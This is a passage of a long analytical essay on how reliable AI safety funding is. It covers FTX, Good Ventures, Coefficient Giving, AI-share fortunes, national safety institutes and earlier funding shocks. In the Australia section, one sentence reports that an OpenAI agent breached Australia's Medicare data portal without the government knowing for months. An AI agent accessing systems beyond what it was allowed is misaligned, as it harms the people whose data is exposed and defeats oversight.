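Open Philanthropy was the most obvious source of replacement money. Besides its grant to the Alignment Research Center, it ran a programme for Future Fund grantees hurt by the collapse. But they had to compete with its existing grantees while it was raising its standards.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and young organisations, was in a weaker position. A student who lost a regrant in November could turn to it, but it was short of money itself. At the end of 2022 it also raised its bar for funding, and by its own ratings would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported spending about $1 million a month in spring 2023 and having $992,870 in reserve on 3 July, enough for about one month. It wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year.

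Open Philanthropy had also supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. To help the fund become more independent, Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 from small donors over six months, up to a total of $3.5 million. The offer was a sensible way to attract new donors, but it also shows how few separate sources of money there were. Grantees with several funders could easily have felt more secure than they were, because those funders could depend on the same donor.

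It is hard to say how far total giving to AI safety fell between 2022 and 2023, or when it recovered. The Future Fund adds about $24 million to the 2022 total if researchers count awards, only about $10.5 million if they count payments, and even less if they subtract later repayments. They can also count the same dollar twice, once when Open Philanthropy gives it to the Long-Term Future Fund and again when that fund awards it to a student.

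These choices also affect how large the recovery appears. If Open Philanthropy and other donors gave $11 million more to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022, a total based on payments would show no fall, while a total based on awards would still show a fall of $13 million. Karnofsky's forecast of flat or rising funding suggests that a long slump is unlikely, but it covered one organisation's giving across several causes. For 2022 and 2023, the losses of individual grantees are much better evidence than any estimate for the whole field.

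### Was FTX a special case?

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and most donors are not criminals, so his fund is a poor guide to how fast philanthropic money usually disappears or to the usual scale of clawbacks. When a donor's shares fall on the stock market, the loss is public and usually takes months, and the donor has no need to ask for old grants back.

But fraud does not explain everything that went wrong. The Future Fund never disclosed an endowment, its donors' wealth came from one business, and it promised grants faster than it paid them. An honest exchange could also have gone bankrupt in a crypto crash and left the same grants unpaid. Some clawback claims would still have been possible, because recovering money that a company gave away without receiving equivalent value requires proof that the company was insolvent, but not that it was dishonest.

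The fall in Meta's shares is a better guide than FTX's collapse to how an ordinary donor's losses affect grantees, although its effect is hard to isolate. When Open Philanthropy raised its bar for funding, Meta's shares were down, but FTX's grantees were also looking for money and the number of applicants was growing. In January 2023 Karnofsky repeated that the fall in Meta's shares was one reason for the higher bar. He also cited the loss of other funding and the growth of the field, but did not say how much each contributed. If FTX had survived, Open Philanthropy would probably have rejected fewer projects. The table compares the two funders on the first four tests.

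| Test | FTX Future Fund | Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall | 100% | none forecast in the total, but about 45% of past grant money fell below the new bar |
| Notice given | none | none for new applicants; current grantees had the rest of their grant period |
| Time to recover | never | less than two months for the pause; no end date for the higher bar |
| Continuity of purpose | ended with the fund | same causes, with a stricter choice of projects |

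Meta's shares were worth more at the end of 2023 than two years earlier. A foundation that kept its shares and spent a little of its capital could have got through the slump without cuts. A foundation's capital relative to its yearly grants is therefore a better sign of its reliability than its donor's latest net worth.

The Future Fund lost its entire staff in a day, and Kettnaker's case shows how a grantee could lose a career in the field within three months. The Alignment Research Center's case shows that quick replacement funding could prevent such losses. The people who left because of Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants are much harder to count, because its grants database lists only the projects it funded. A researcher who was refused a renewal and took a job elsewhere would stop appearing in it.

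## Dependence on a few donors and their choices

A donor can also stop funding a field while still rich. Good Ventures stopped funding several areas in June 2024, even though its total giving was growing. Private funding for AI safety has grown enormously since then, but one funder supplied most of it in 2025. Much of the new wealth behind this funding is in shares of AI companies, which could lose value as quickly as they gained it.

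### The withdrawal of 2024

Good Ventures announced that it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, add no new causes in the near term. The exits affected less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the grantees immediately affected, and it stressed that the decision was its own, not Open Philanthropy's staff's.

It said the reason was a shortage of attention, not money. It had added many areas in a couple of years while raising its giving towards the rate needed to eventually spend its whole fortune. Each new area took up the funder's leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to have fewer strategies and feel "more bought in" to them.

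Dustin Moskovitz said in public replies that he felt responsible for what grantees did with his money, and that some grants had brought him criticism, political risk and demands on his time. He had first tried to deal with the troublesome grants one by one, but couldn't predict from an application which ones they would be. He therefore cut more broadly and accepted that some good projects would lose funding. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that this worked more like a blacklist, since a group could lose support because of its associations even if its work on AI safety was good.

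Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas. Grantees worked out much of it in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a public thread from later that year. They named wild animals and farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects. Open Philanthropy had also stopped funding community-building work with high-school students. The area closest to AI safety was digital minds research, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this area, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

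The losses described in the thread also fell unevenly. The Shrimp Welfare Project had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80-90% of its funding, but its grant ran until the end of 2025, which gave it about 18 months to find a replacement. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to cover the gap through 2026. It also stepped in for the Wild Animal Initiative and for the insect work at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Rethink Priorities still had no secure funding for its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals, and thought it had probably also lost significant funding for research on digital minds. Leaf, which works with teenagers, had not found a replacement funder.

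The Navigation Fund's rescue was quick and generous, but it replaced one dominant funder with another. Its three commitments also run only through 2026, so all three grantees have to ask the same foundation to renew their grants at about the same time.

Contributors to the thread disagreed about whether politics had influenced the cuts. Some said that Open Philanthropy would no longer support American groups with right-wing associations, which one participant denied. Others pointed to earlier grants to the Niskanen Center and the American Conservative Union. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds and said it would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. This gives the complaint some support, because it suggests that Good Ventures had been turning down some right-of-centre work.

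Good Ventures refused to fund work on digital minds for about 16 months. That is short compared with a government programme, but long enough for a researcher to move to another subject. Good Ventures' total giving showed no fall, even though the areas it left lost all its support. By contrast, a change of remit at AISI in 2025 affected the whole institute but not its budget.

The decision also had indirect effects. Open Philanthropy decided to move a programme that supported effective altruism groups at universities out of its portfolio. It said that such small grants took an unusual amount of effort and that the move fitted Good Ventures' wish for fewer strategies, though Good Ventures had not ordered it. A grantee can therefore lose a funder because its grant takes too much effort to administer, even if nobody doubts the value of its work.

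### Fast growth, mostly from one funder

Most AI safety grantees did very well in the years after the withdrawal. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, up more than 50% from the year before. Its grants for technical AI safety, meaning research on the systems themselves, rose from $46 million to $157 million. Berger says that the team started slowly, then concluded in early 2025 that the field had enough good research ideas but lacked money and people. The team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process.

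The speed of that increase is itself a risk. A return to the 2024 level would cut technical grants by 71%, and many grantees have presumably hired people since 2024.

Other donors gave $200 million or more in 2025, about a fifth of the total, up from roughly 15% in 2024. Good Ventures still provided about four-fifths. The organisation has begun to diversify its funding, but Moskovitz and Cari Tuna could still undo most of its growth by themselves.

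Figures for the whole field are less reliable. An informal digest of AI safety funders, compiled in August 2026 from public information, gives these estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m | a guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | growth in the first half, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | an estimate from early grants and a wider plan |
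| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | the funder's own target, in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | middle of an announced range |
| Six smaller funders | $29m | $63m | mixed; two have no forecast and stay level here |
| Total | $554m | $1,793m | |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so its figure covers other people's money. The estimates may also count some dollars twice. Even the $400 million for 2025 is uncertain. It comes from 226 grants in Coefficient Giving's public database, which cover policy and training as well as technical research. Berger counts more than 200 grants in technical safety alone, so the database probably leaves some out, which would make the true figure higher.

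The $1 billion for 2026 looks too high. It would match what Coefficient Giving spent on all its causes in 2025, and its AI giving would have to rise by 150% in one year. Berger wrote in March 2026 that he hoped AI giving would increase dramatically that year but that it might not, because his staff had limited time and some would spend it starting organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. The digest is five months newer than his letter, so its compiler could have known about a faster start to the year. Berger published his last two yearly reviews in March, so his own count for 2026 is unlikely to appear before spring 2027.

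Coefficient Giving's share of the field depends heavily on this one number.

| Case | Coefficient Giving | Everyone else | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as estimated | $400m | $154m | 72% |
| 2026, all the estimates come true | $1,000m | $793m | 56% |
| 2026, Coefficient Giving stays level and the others grow | $400m | $793m | 34% |
| 2026, Coefficient Giving grows and the others stay level | $1,000m | $154m | 87% |

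The third row would be a major change, since Coefficient Giving would no longer provide most of the money. But it depends on Longview growing almost sixfold and on the OpenAI Foundation spending $250 million in a field where it spent nothing the year before. The 2025 figures are a safer basis for planning. In that year, a 25% cut by Coefficient Giving would have removed $100 million, more than Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave combined.

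### Fortunes made of AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its 2024 tax return, *2024 IRS990 OpenAI*, lists net assets of $14.0 million at the end of that year. After the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times, reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025.

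Hardly any of the foundation's wealth is cash, and the Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that much of it exists on paper. The rights to more shares seem to be those OpenAI described at the restructuring, when it said the foundation would receive additional ownership if the company reached a valuation milestone. A fall in OpenAI's value could therefore reduce the value of the foundation's existing stake and make it less likely to receive the extra shares.

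The OpenAI Foundation has promised much less than it holds in assets. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience, but it set no time frame, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, promised at least $1 billion over the next year in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*. $1 billion would be 0.6% of the assets the foundation held at the end of 2025. The 5% rule would require a private foundation of that size to pay out more than $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so the rule presumably doesn't apply.

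凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the New York Times, said in December 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Both figures are far above the roughly $41 million it gave in 2025, and the approvals reached the promised sum about four months early.

Only some of the money is for AI safety. Taylor divided it among life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. AI resilience covers children's use of AI, protection against epidemics, and the safety of AI models. If the billion were split evenly among the four areas, and the AI resilience share evenly among its three parts, model safety would get about $83 million. The digest's $250 million is an even share for all of AI resilience, so it could easily overstate the sum for AI safety. In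 October 2026 the foundation gave another $50 million to 163 local nonprofits working on community services, the arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

The foundation's history is another reason for grantees to be cautious. WTOP reports that the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell 94%, from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after it had set up a company to do most of its work. Much of the research presumably continued inside the company. In 2024 the nonprofit granted only $7.6 million.

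The OpenAI Foundation's independence is also in doubt. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of OpenAI's critics, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk" (Altman is OpenAI's chief executive). A research group that used the foundation's money to test OpenAI's models would depend for funding on the board that controls OpenAI. Even if the foundation never interfered, the group's leaders might hesitate to publish a damaging result.

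The Anthropic money is at an earlier stage. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven Anthropic founders were pledging to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes had estimated their fortunes at about $3.7 billion each, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. That estimate did not include talks that reportedly valued Anthropic at $350 billion, up from $183 billion. By June the valuation had reached $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). If the founders' wealth had grown in proportion, the pledge would be worth about $109 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because new investors dilute the founders' stakes, but the estimates show how much a pledge's value can change in a few months.

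The founders' pledge is a public statement of intent that does not reserve any money for AI safety. Fortune mentions no deadline, named recipients or sum already paid. Anthropic's staff have separately committed shares that could be worth billions, and the company says it will match them. Of all these commitments, only the shares that staff have already transferred to a charity or a donor-advised fund cannot be withdrawn.

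| Source | What the donors have promised | What already belongs to a charity | What they have paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25bn, with no time frame | shares and rights worth $167bn at the end of 2025 | about $41m in 2025, several hundred million dollars in 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders | 80% of their wealth | no amount reported | no amount reported |
| Anthropic's staff | shares that could be worth billions | no amount reported | no amount reported |

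A stock market listing would make these fortunes easier to spend. Shareholders in a private company can usually sell only when the company allows it, often in occasional organised sales. After a listing they can sell to anyone, typically after a waiting period of about six months. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. OpenAI did the same that month but said it had not decided on the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy. Grant seekers who expect a surge of donations in a particular quarter are therefore depending on market conditions and on how long the legal work takes.

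A listing also makes losses more visible. A private company's valuation usually comes from its last funding round and can stay the same for months while the company's prospects get worse. A listed company gets a new price every trading day. Donors whose shares were privately valued at $20 billion might learn within a week of trading that the shares are worth half that, before they can sell any.

### What a 60% fall would do to giving

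Suppose a donor has $10 billion, 80% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% of the total each year. The AI shares then lose 60% of their value while everything else stays the same.

| | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $8.0bn | $3.2bn |
| Other assets | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Total wealth | $10.0bn | $5.2bn |
| Yearly giving at 5% | $500m | $260m |

Suppose a donor holds 80% of their wealth in AI shares and gives a fixed percentage of that wealth, currently $500 million. If AI shares fall by 60%, giving falls by 48%, to $260 million. The shares would then have to rise by 150% to bring giving back to $500 million. If the donor had held only 20% in AI shares, the same crash would have reduced giving by 12%.

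A grantee that gets 70% of its budget from this donor would lose about a third of its income if its grant were cut in proportion. A reserve worth six months of spending would fill that gap for almost 18 months. That is long enough to look for new funders, but the search could fail if the most promising ones hold the same stock and also have less to give.

A fall on this scale is realistic. Open Philanthropy (2024) reported that its available assets fell by half during the 2022 market decline and then recovered half of the loss. That left them at three quarters of their original value. If it had strictly given away a fixed share of its assets, its grants would have followed the same path. It avoided this by giving away a larger share of what was left.

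The donor in the example could do the same. Giving $500 million a year out of $5.2 billion means spending 9.6% of the remaining wealth in the first year. If the investments earn 5% a year after inflation, the money lasts about 15 years. Many people who work on AI safety think the next 15 years matter most, so this could be worthwhile. But the donor would have to choose it during a crash, without knowing whether the shares would drop again.

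A gentler rule is to give 5% of the average wealth over the last three years. Giving would then fall from $500 million to $420 million in the first year, $340 million in the second and $260 million in the third. It ends at the same level as under the strict rule, but grantees have two more years to prepare and receive $240 million more over the three years. University endowments often use rules of this kind. A donor could adopt one at almost no cost while prices are high, yet funders rarely tell grantees what rule they follow.

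### Ways to make private money steadier

Multi-year grants are the simplest remedy, and the Shrimp Welfare Project's 18 months of notice show how well they can work. But they protect people who already have a grant and shift the cut onto everyone else. Suppose the donor in the example makes only three-year grants, a third of which come up for renewal each year, and afterwards tries to limit yearly payments to $260 million.

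| Year | Owed on grants already signed | Left for new grants and renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $333m | $167m |
| First year after | $333m | nothing, with $73m over budget |
| Second year | $167m | $93m |
| Third year | $93m | $167m |
| Fourth year | $260m | nothing |

In the first year the donor can only honour existing commitments, so a good research group could lose all its funding just because its grant ended that year. The donor has no money for new grants in the fourth year either, because all the grants made after the crash are still running. A sensible foundation would smooth this out by holding some money back in the third year. But the example shows that longer grants need a reserve behind them, because without one they mainly change which grantees lose funding.

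Pooled funds combine money from several donors, so if one loses interest, the others can keep a grantee going, and no single donor has to defend every grant in public. Moskovitz said in 2024 that his power over Open Philanthropy came mostly from the lack of other donors, and that he would welcome some. The benefit of pooling depends on who contributes. The Long-Term Future Fund had many small donors but still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and a pool filled by OpenAI and Anthropic shareholders would shrink if the AI industry did.

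Pools can also be short-lived. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) mentions a $1 million grant that OpenAI's nonprofit made in 2024 to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which has since disbanded. A newer pool, Lightcone Commons, shows how donors' relationships can mend. Habryka, one of the sharpest critics of Moskovitz's withdrawal, leads the fund and announced it in 2026 with initial money from Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and others. At about $20 million in its first year, the fund could replace only a small part of what Coefficient Giving provides.

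Some people want rich donors to spend faster, before their shares can fall in value. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, described Good Ventures as approaching the rate of giving that would fit its founders' plan to spend down their fortune. Faster spending funds more work while AI is developing quickly, and a market crash cannot reduce grants already spent on research. But it makes yearly giving less steady, because giving will eventually drop from a higher peak. The field also has to be able to use the money, and Berger says grantmakers' time is already scarce.

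Selling shares early steadies funding much more than spending early does. If the OpenAI Foundation sold a tenth of the holdings it reported for the end of 2025, it would have $16.7 billion in safer assets, enough to give $1 billion a year for more than 16 years even if OpenAI's shares became worthless. It might not be able to sell that much at once, and a large sale could push the price down. It would also miss any later growth in the value of the shares it sold, which is presumably why founders and foundations so often wait too long. A grantee estimating how many years of grants a funder could afford should mainly count the funder's assets other than those shares.

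Endowments reduce dependence on donors the most, because the donor gives a lump sum once and an independent organisation lives on the returns. If those returns are 5% a year after inflation, an institute that spends $10 million a year needs an endowment of $200 million. An endowment large enough to fund all the AI safety giving that the digest counted in 2025 would take about $11 billion. That is a huge sum for Coefficient Giving, but less than 7% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets.

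Donors have good reasons to hesitate before endowing institutes. An endowed institute could still be studying the problems of 2026 in 2046, and nobody could make it change. Donors who expect the decisive years to come soon would also rather spend $200 million now than $10 million a year forever. Moskovitz once proposed giving an endowment to an independent grantmaker, partly so he would no longer have to answer for its choices. His team told him critics would blame him anyway, and he came to agree.

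A fund with a fixed end date would avoid some of these problems. At the same 5% return, about $77 million would pay an institute $10 million a year for ten years, and the donor could give it all on the first day. The staff would know how long their funding would last. The donor could not take the money back after a change of heart, and the fund would be protected from a crash in AI shares if the trustees invested it outside the AI industry.

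## What other countries and other fields show

Britain and the United States together have fewer than seven years of AI safety budgets to study, and one funder dominates the record of private giving. Institutes in other countries add a few cases, but most are even newer. Research agencies and foundations in older fields have much longer funding records, which include slumps and withdrawals that have been rare in AI safety.

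### Canada's five-year promise

Justin Trudeau's government promised an AI safety institute in April 2024, shortly before the federal budget, as The Logic reported. The institute opened that November with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Four months later, Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as prime minister.

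The promise survived the change of prime minister, and an early contract may have helped. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists a C$27 million agreement with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit in Toronto, for research on AI safety from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. Trudeau's ministers had therefore committed 54% of the five-year budget in a signed agreement with an outside body before he left. Carney's government could probably have cut the funding, because such Canadian agreements normally allow smaller payments if Parliament votes less money, but the researchers CIFAR pays would have noticed. The register gives the agreement's value but not the payments, so CIFAR could have received much less than its share so far.

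Some of the money has reached researchers. The department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025) reports that CIFAR announced the first ten projects in June 2025, 14 months after Trudeau's promise and three months after Carney took office. The institute had also started 13 projects with the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents. One of CIFAR's later projects studies bias against dialects, so Canada still funds the kind of work that AISI gave up in 2025.

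In June 2026 Carney's government promised the institute another C$50 million, according to the department's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026). *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* allocates the money to tracking new risks, technical research and model evaluations, but doesn't specify how long it has to last. If the government spreads it evenly over the strategy's five years, the institute's budget would double to about C$20 million a year until March 2029, when the original funding runs out. It would then fall back to C$10 million a year unless a later government renewed that funding.

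The institute is a small part of Canada's AI strategy. The government aims to raise the use of AI from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) puts the strategy's initial investment at C$2.7 billion, of which the institute gets less than 2%. In September 2026 Canada also announced C$150 million for LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, alongside €100 million from Germany. Canada's contribution is three times what the institute gained in June. According to BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?*, the government is also exploring a "Technology Stability Board" to assess whether advanced models are safe and stay under human control, which seems very similar to the institute's own job.

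Canada's experience is encouraging evidence for multi-year promises, but a fairly weak test of them. Trudeau and Carney both led the Liberal Party, so the institute hasn't yet operated under a governing party that had opposed its founders.

### Australia's small but open-ended budget

Australia agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to set up an institute, but did not announce one until November 2025. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, promised in an interview published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources that it would be "fully funded and operating in 2026". Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that the institute replaced a planned advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory rules. The government's plan had therefore shifted from preparing regulation to testing and advice before the institute spent any money.

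The Australian institute's budget is A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million in the first year and an average of A$8.8 million in each of the other three. From 2029-30 it gets A$7.9 million a year with no end date, according to iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m*. That is about 10% below the average for the previous three years, a fall similar to the 9% that DSIT planned for AISI. But low permanent funding could prove steadier than a large sum with an end date, because "ongoing" money stays in the budget until a government removes it, whereas AISI and the Canadian institute must ask for new money when their present allocations end.

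iTnews also gives the early funding as almost A$30 million in each of the four years. That is almost certainly a slip, since Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists 29.8, in millions, for establishing the institute, and the later A$7.9 million a year would make little sense for a body four times as large.

David Pocock, an independent Australian senator, complained that Britain's institute had A$120 million a year. Australia's institute averages about A$7.5 million a year, a sixteenth of that. Ayres replied, correctly, that the Australian institute sits inside a government department, as the British and Canadian ones do, and said it would get "stronger and better over time". His reply did not address the difference in funding.

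The institute may soon have a bigger job. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, responded in November with plans for a regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the institute would independently assess AI models, and the regulator could penalise companies that refused the assessments. A government would find it awkward to close a body its regulator depends on. But if an evaluator costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, A$8.8 million pays for 35 people and no computing time, so the new duties would need new money.

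### Institutes inside a larger host

Singapore, South Korea and the European Union are harder to compare because their safety bodies share a budget with a larger host organisation. In 2024, Singapore named an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. The centre had been promised S$50 million in 2022 for research on trustworthy technology in general, so that sum is a poor guide to how much it now spends on AI safety.

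| Body | Published money | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years, then another C$50m with no stated period | federal innovation department |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9m over four years, then A$7.9m a year | federal industry department |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50m for its parent centre; no separate figure readily available | Nanyang Technological University |
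| South Korean AI Safety Institute | no separate figure readily available | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) |
| EU AI Office | no separate figure readily available for its safety work | European Commission |

South Korea's institute faced the hardest political test of the five. It opened on 27 November 2024, and six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Parliament impeached him, the constitutional court removed him, and the opposition's Lee Jae-myung won the election of June 2025. The institute carried on, and the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gave it a legal basis. Its host, ETRI, probably helped too, because it is a large state laboratory that has outlasted many presidents. But the institute has no separate budget, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept its funding.

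The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis, since the EU's AI Act gives it the job of enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. A new Commission could not simply drop that task, though it could still underfund the technical staff. The office also promotes the use of AI, so its total headcount overstates the number of people working on safety. The EU sets its budget in seven-year frameworks, so the office can plan further ahead than any national institute. The current framework ends in 2027, and the negotiations for the next one will be the first real test of the office's funding.

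### A doubled budget and the squeeze after it

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, lost purchasing power after a period of fast growth ended. Congress doubled the budget in five years, from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Ten years later it was about $29 billion, but research costs had risen much faster, so it bought roughly a fifth less than in 2003. A $10 billion stimulus in 2009 gave laboratories some relief for about two years. The budget's purchasing power took close to two decades to return to its 2003 level.

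Applicants fared much worse than one would expect from the total. In 2003 NIH received about 35,000 applications for research project grants and funded 30% of them. In 2013 it received nearly 50,000 and funded 17%. Awards fell by about a fifth, from roughly 10,400 to 8,300, so the growth in applications lowered the success rate more than the drop in awards did.

The doubling had caused much of that growth. Universities put up buildings and hired scientists who were expected to bring in their own grants, and those scientists trained doctoral students who later applied too. Since NIH grants usually last about four years, most of each year's money was already promised to existing projects, so little was left for newcomers when the budget stopped growing. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) argue in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that a smoother increase would have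 been better, because the stop was particularly hard on young researchers.

AI safety has grown faster than NIH ever did. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical grants in a single year, and training programmes such as MATS bring in new applicants every few months. If funding levelled off, rejection rates could rise sharply without any funder making cuts. The comparison is imperfect because biomedical laboratories need expensive buildings, and young biologists have fewer well-paid alternatives than machine-learning researchers. A slump in AI safety funding might therefore leave fewer scientists unemployed than one in biomedicine, but lose more of them to companies.

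### What a short gap does to a laboratory

Even a funding interruption of a few weeks can end careers. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories whose main NIH grant, called an R01, came up for renewal. Some got the new money on time, while others waited more than 30 days before NIH renewed their grant. They linked university payroll data to tax and census records, then compared how employment in the two groups changed after the old grant expired. This design controls for differences between laboratories that stay constant over time, such as general quality, but not for every problem that might have arisen just before a renewal.

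In laboratories with only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance that a staff member would have no job in the United States by three percentage points, or about 40%. Around half of those people seem to have left the country permanently, and they were far less likely to publish afterwards. Staff who experienced a gap but kept working in the United States earned about 20% less than those whose laboratories had no gap. Students, postdoctoral researchers and support staff suffered more than professors.

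*Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2023) found that funding delays reduced laboratories' spending, but that laboratories with other grants to draw on cut back much less. A laboratory with two funders whose grants end in different years can move people between projects until the late money arrives.

AI safety groups face similar funding gaps when Congress passes a stopgap law or a foundation takes an extra two months to decide. The exact percentages probably don't apply to them, since few AI researchers would stay jobless for long. But a small non-profit with one main grant is in much the same position as a laboratory with one R01, and its junior staff would be wise to look for other jobs before the money runs out.

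### Britain's aid cut of 2021

Governments sometimes withdraw money they have already awarded. In November 2020 Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, announced that Britain would cut foreign aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income because of the cost of the pandemic. Part of the aid budget paid for research with poorer countries on subjects such as infectious disease and climate. In March 2021 UKRI, the public research funder, told universities that it would have £125 million for this work in the coming year, £120 million less than it had already promised to grant holders.

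After the aid cut, UKRI could pay only 51% of its commitments to aid-funded research. It stopped making new awards of this kind and asked universities to delay, shrink or end existing projects. Researchers had known for four months that aid would fall, but they learned the size of the gap only about three weeks before the financial year began. Some had partners abroad who employed local staff and had no other funder.

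A 2015 act made Britain's 0.7% aid target a legal duty, but a minister who missed it only had to explain why to Parliament, and the act ruled out enforcement by the courts. Sunak called the cut temporary. But in February 2025 the Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that aid would fall further, to 0.3% by 2027, so it has not yet recovered. Supporters of Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law could learn from this that a legal duty protects funding only if somebody can enforce it.

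Like AISI, the research grants were much smaller than the aid budget. They still lost their funding because they were part of a budget the chancellor wanted to reduce. AISI could lose funding in the same way if ministers decided to cut DSIT's research spending as a whole.

### The American grant terminations of 2025

The Trump administration ended existing grants for a different reason. From February 2025, NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other basic research, together cancelled thousands of awards. Many concerned diversity, transgender health, misinformation or vaccine hesitancy. The agencies mostly relied on a rule letting them end grants that no longer serve their priorities. A new administration can change those priorities without asking Congress for a new budget.

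*Characterization of Research Grant Terminations at the National Institutes of Health* (Liu, Kadakia and colleagues, 2025) counts 694 NIH grants terminated in about six weeks in spring 2025. The grants were worth $1.8 billion, but laboratories had already spent about 70% of that. The unspent $544 million is a better measure of the direct loss, although stopping a trial before its final year may also waste much of the earlier spending.

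The courts only partly protected these grants. In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that many of the NIH terminations were illegal, and the agency restored a large number of grants. In August the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the government stop paying while the case continued, reasoning that claims for grant money probably belonged in another court. Laboratories had to decide whether to keep their staff without knowing which ruling would last.

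Congress meanwhile largely rejected the president's request to cut NSF by 57% and NIH by about 40% in fiscal 2026. In early 2026 it gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before, and gave NIH slightly more than the year before. Judged by largest fall, both agencies did very well. But a researcher whose grant ended in April 2025 gained nothing from the 2026 appropriations unless the agency restored her grant or she won another.

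CAISI does most of its work with its own staff, so it has fewer outside grants to cancel. University researchers who work on AI safety with NSF money are more likely to lose their funding, especially if they study bias or misinformation. Tests of cyber and biological risks are less likely to lose funding because the administration supports them.

### American foundations in the financial crisis

Giving by US foundations as a whole held steady through the 2008 market crash, the worst in recent decades. According to the Foundation Center, which tracked American grantmaking, foundations' assets fell by about 17% in 2008. Their giving still rose that year, then fell by only about 2% in 2009 and stayed almost level in 2010.

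Foundations managed this partly because many base their budgets on average asset values over several years. They also had multi-year grants to honour, and some chose to spend a larger share of their remaining assets. Markets began to recover in 2009, before those averages fully reflected the crash. Foundations would have found a five-year crash much harder to withstand.

The total also combined the giving of some 75,000 foundations with different investments and interests. If one halved its giving, thousands of others could make up the difference. We can't expect AI safety funding to be as steady while it depends so heavily on one foundation and on AI shares.

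### The charities that Madoff ruined

A few foundations did collapse during those same years. Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, had run a fraud in which he paid old investors with new investors' money. The JEHT Foundation gave more than $20 million a year, mainly for criminal justice reform, and its donors had invested their money with Madoff. Four days after his arrest on 11 December 2008, the foundation announced that it would stop all grants immediately and close by the end of January. The Picower Foundation, which had believed it owned about $1 billion, also closed. It had supported brain research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among other work.

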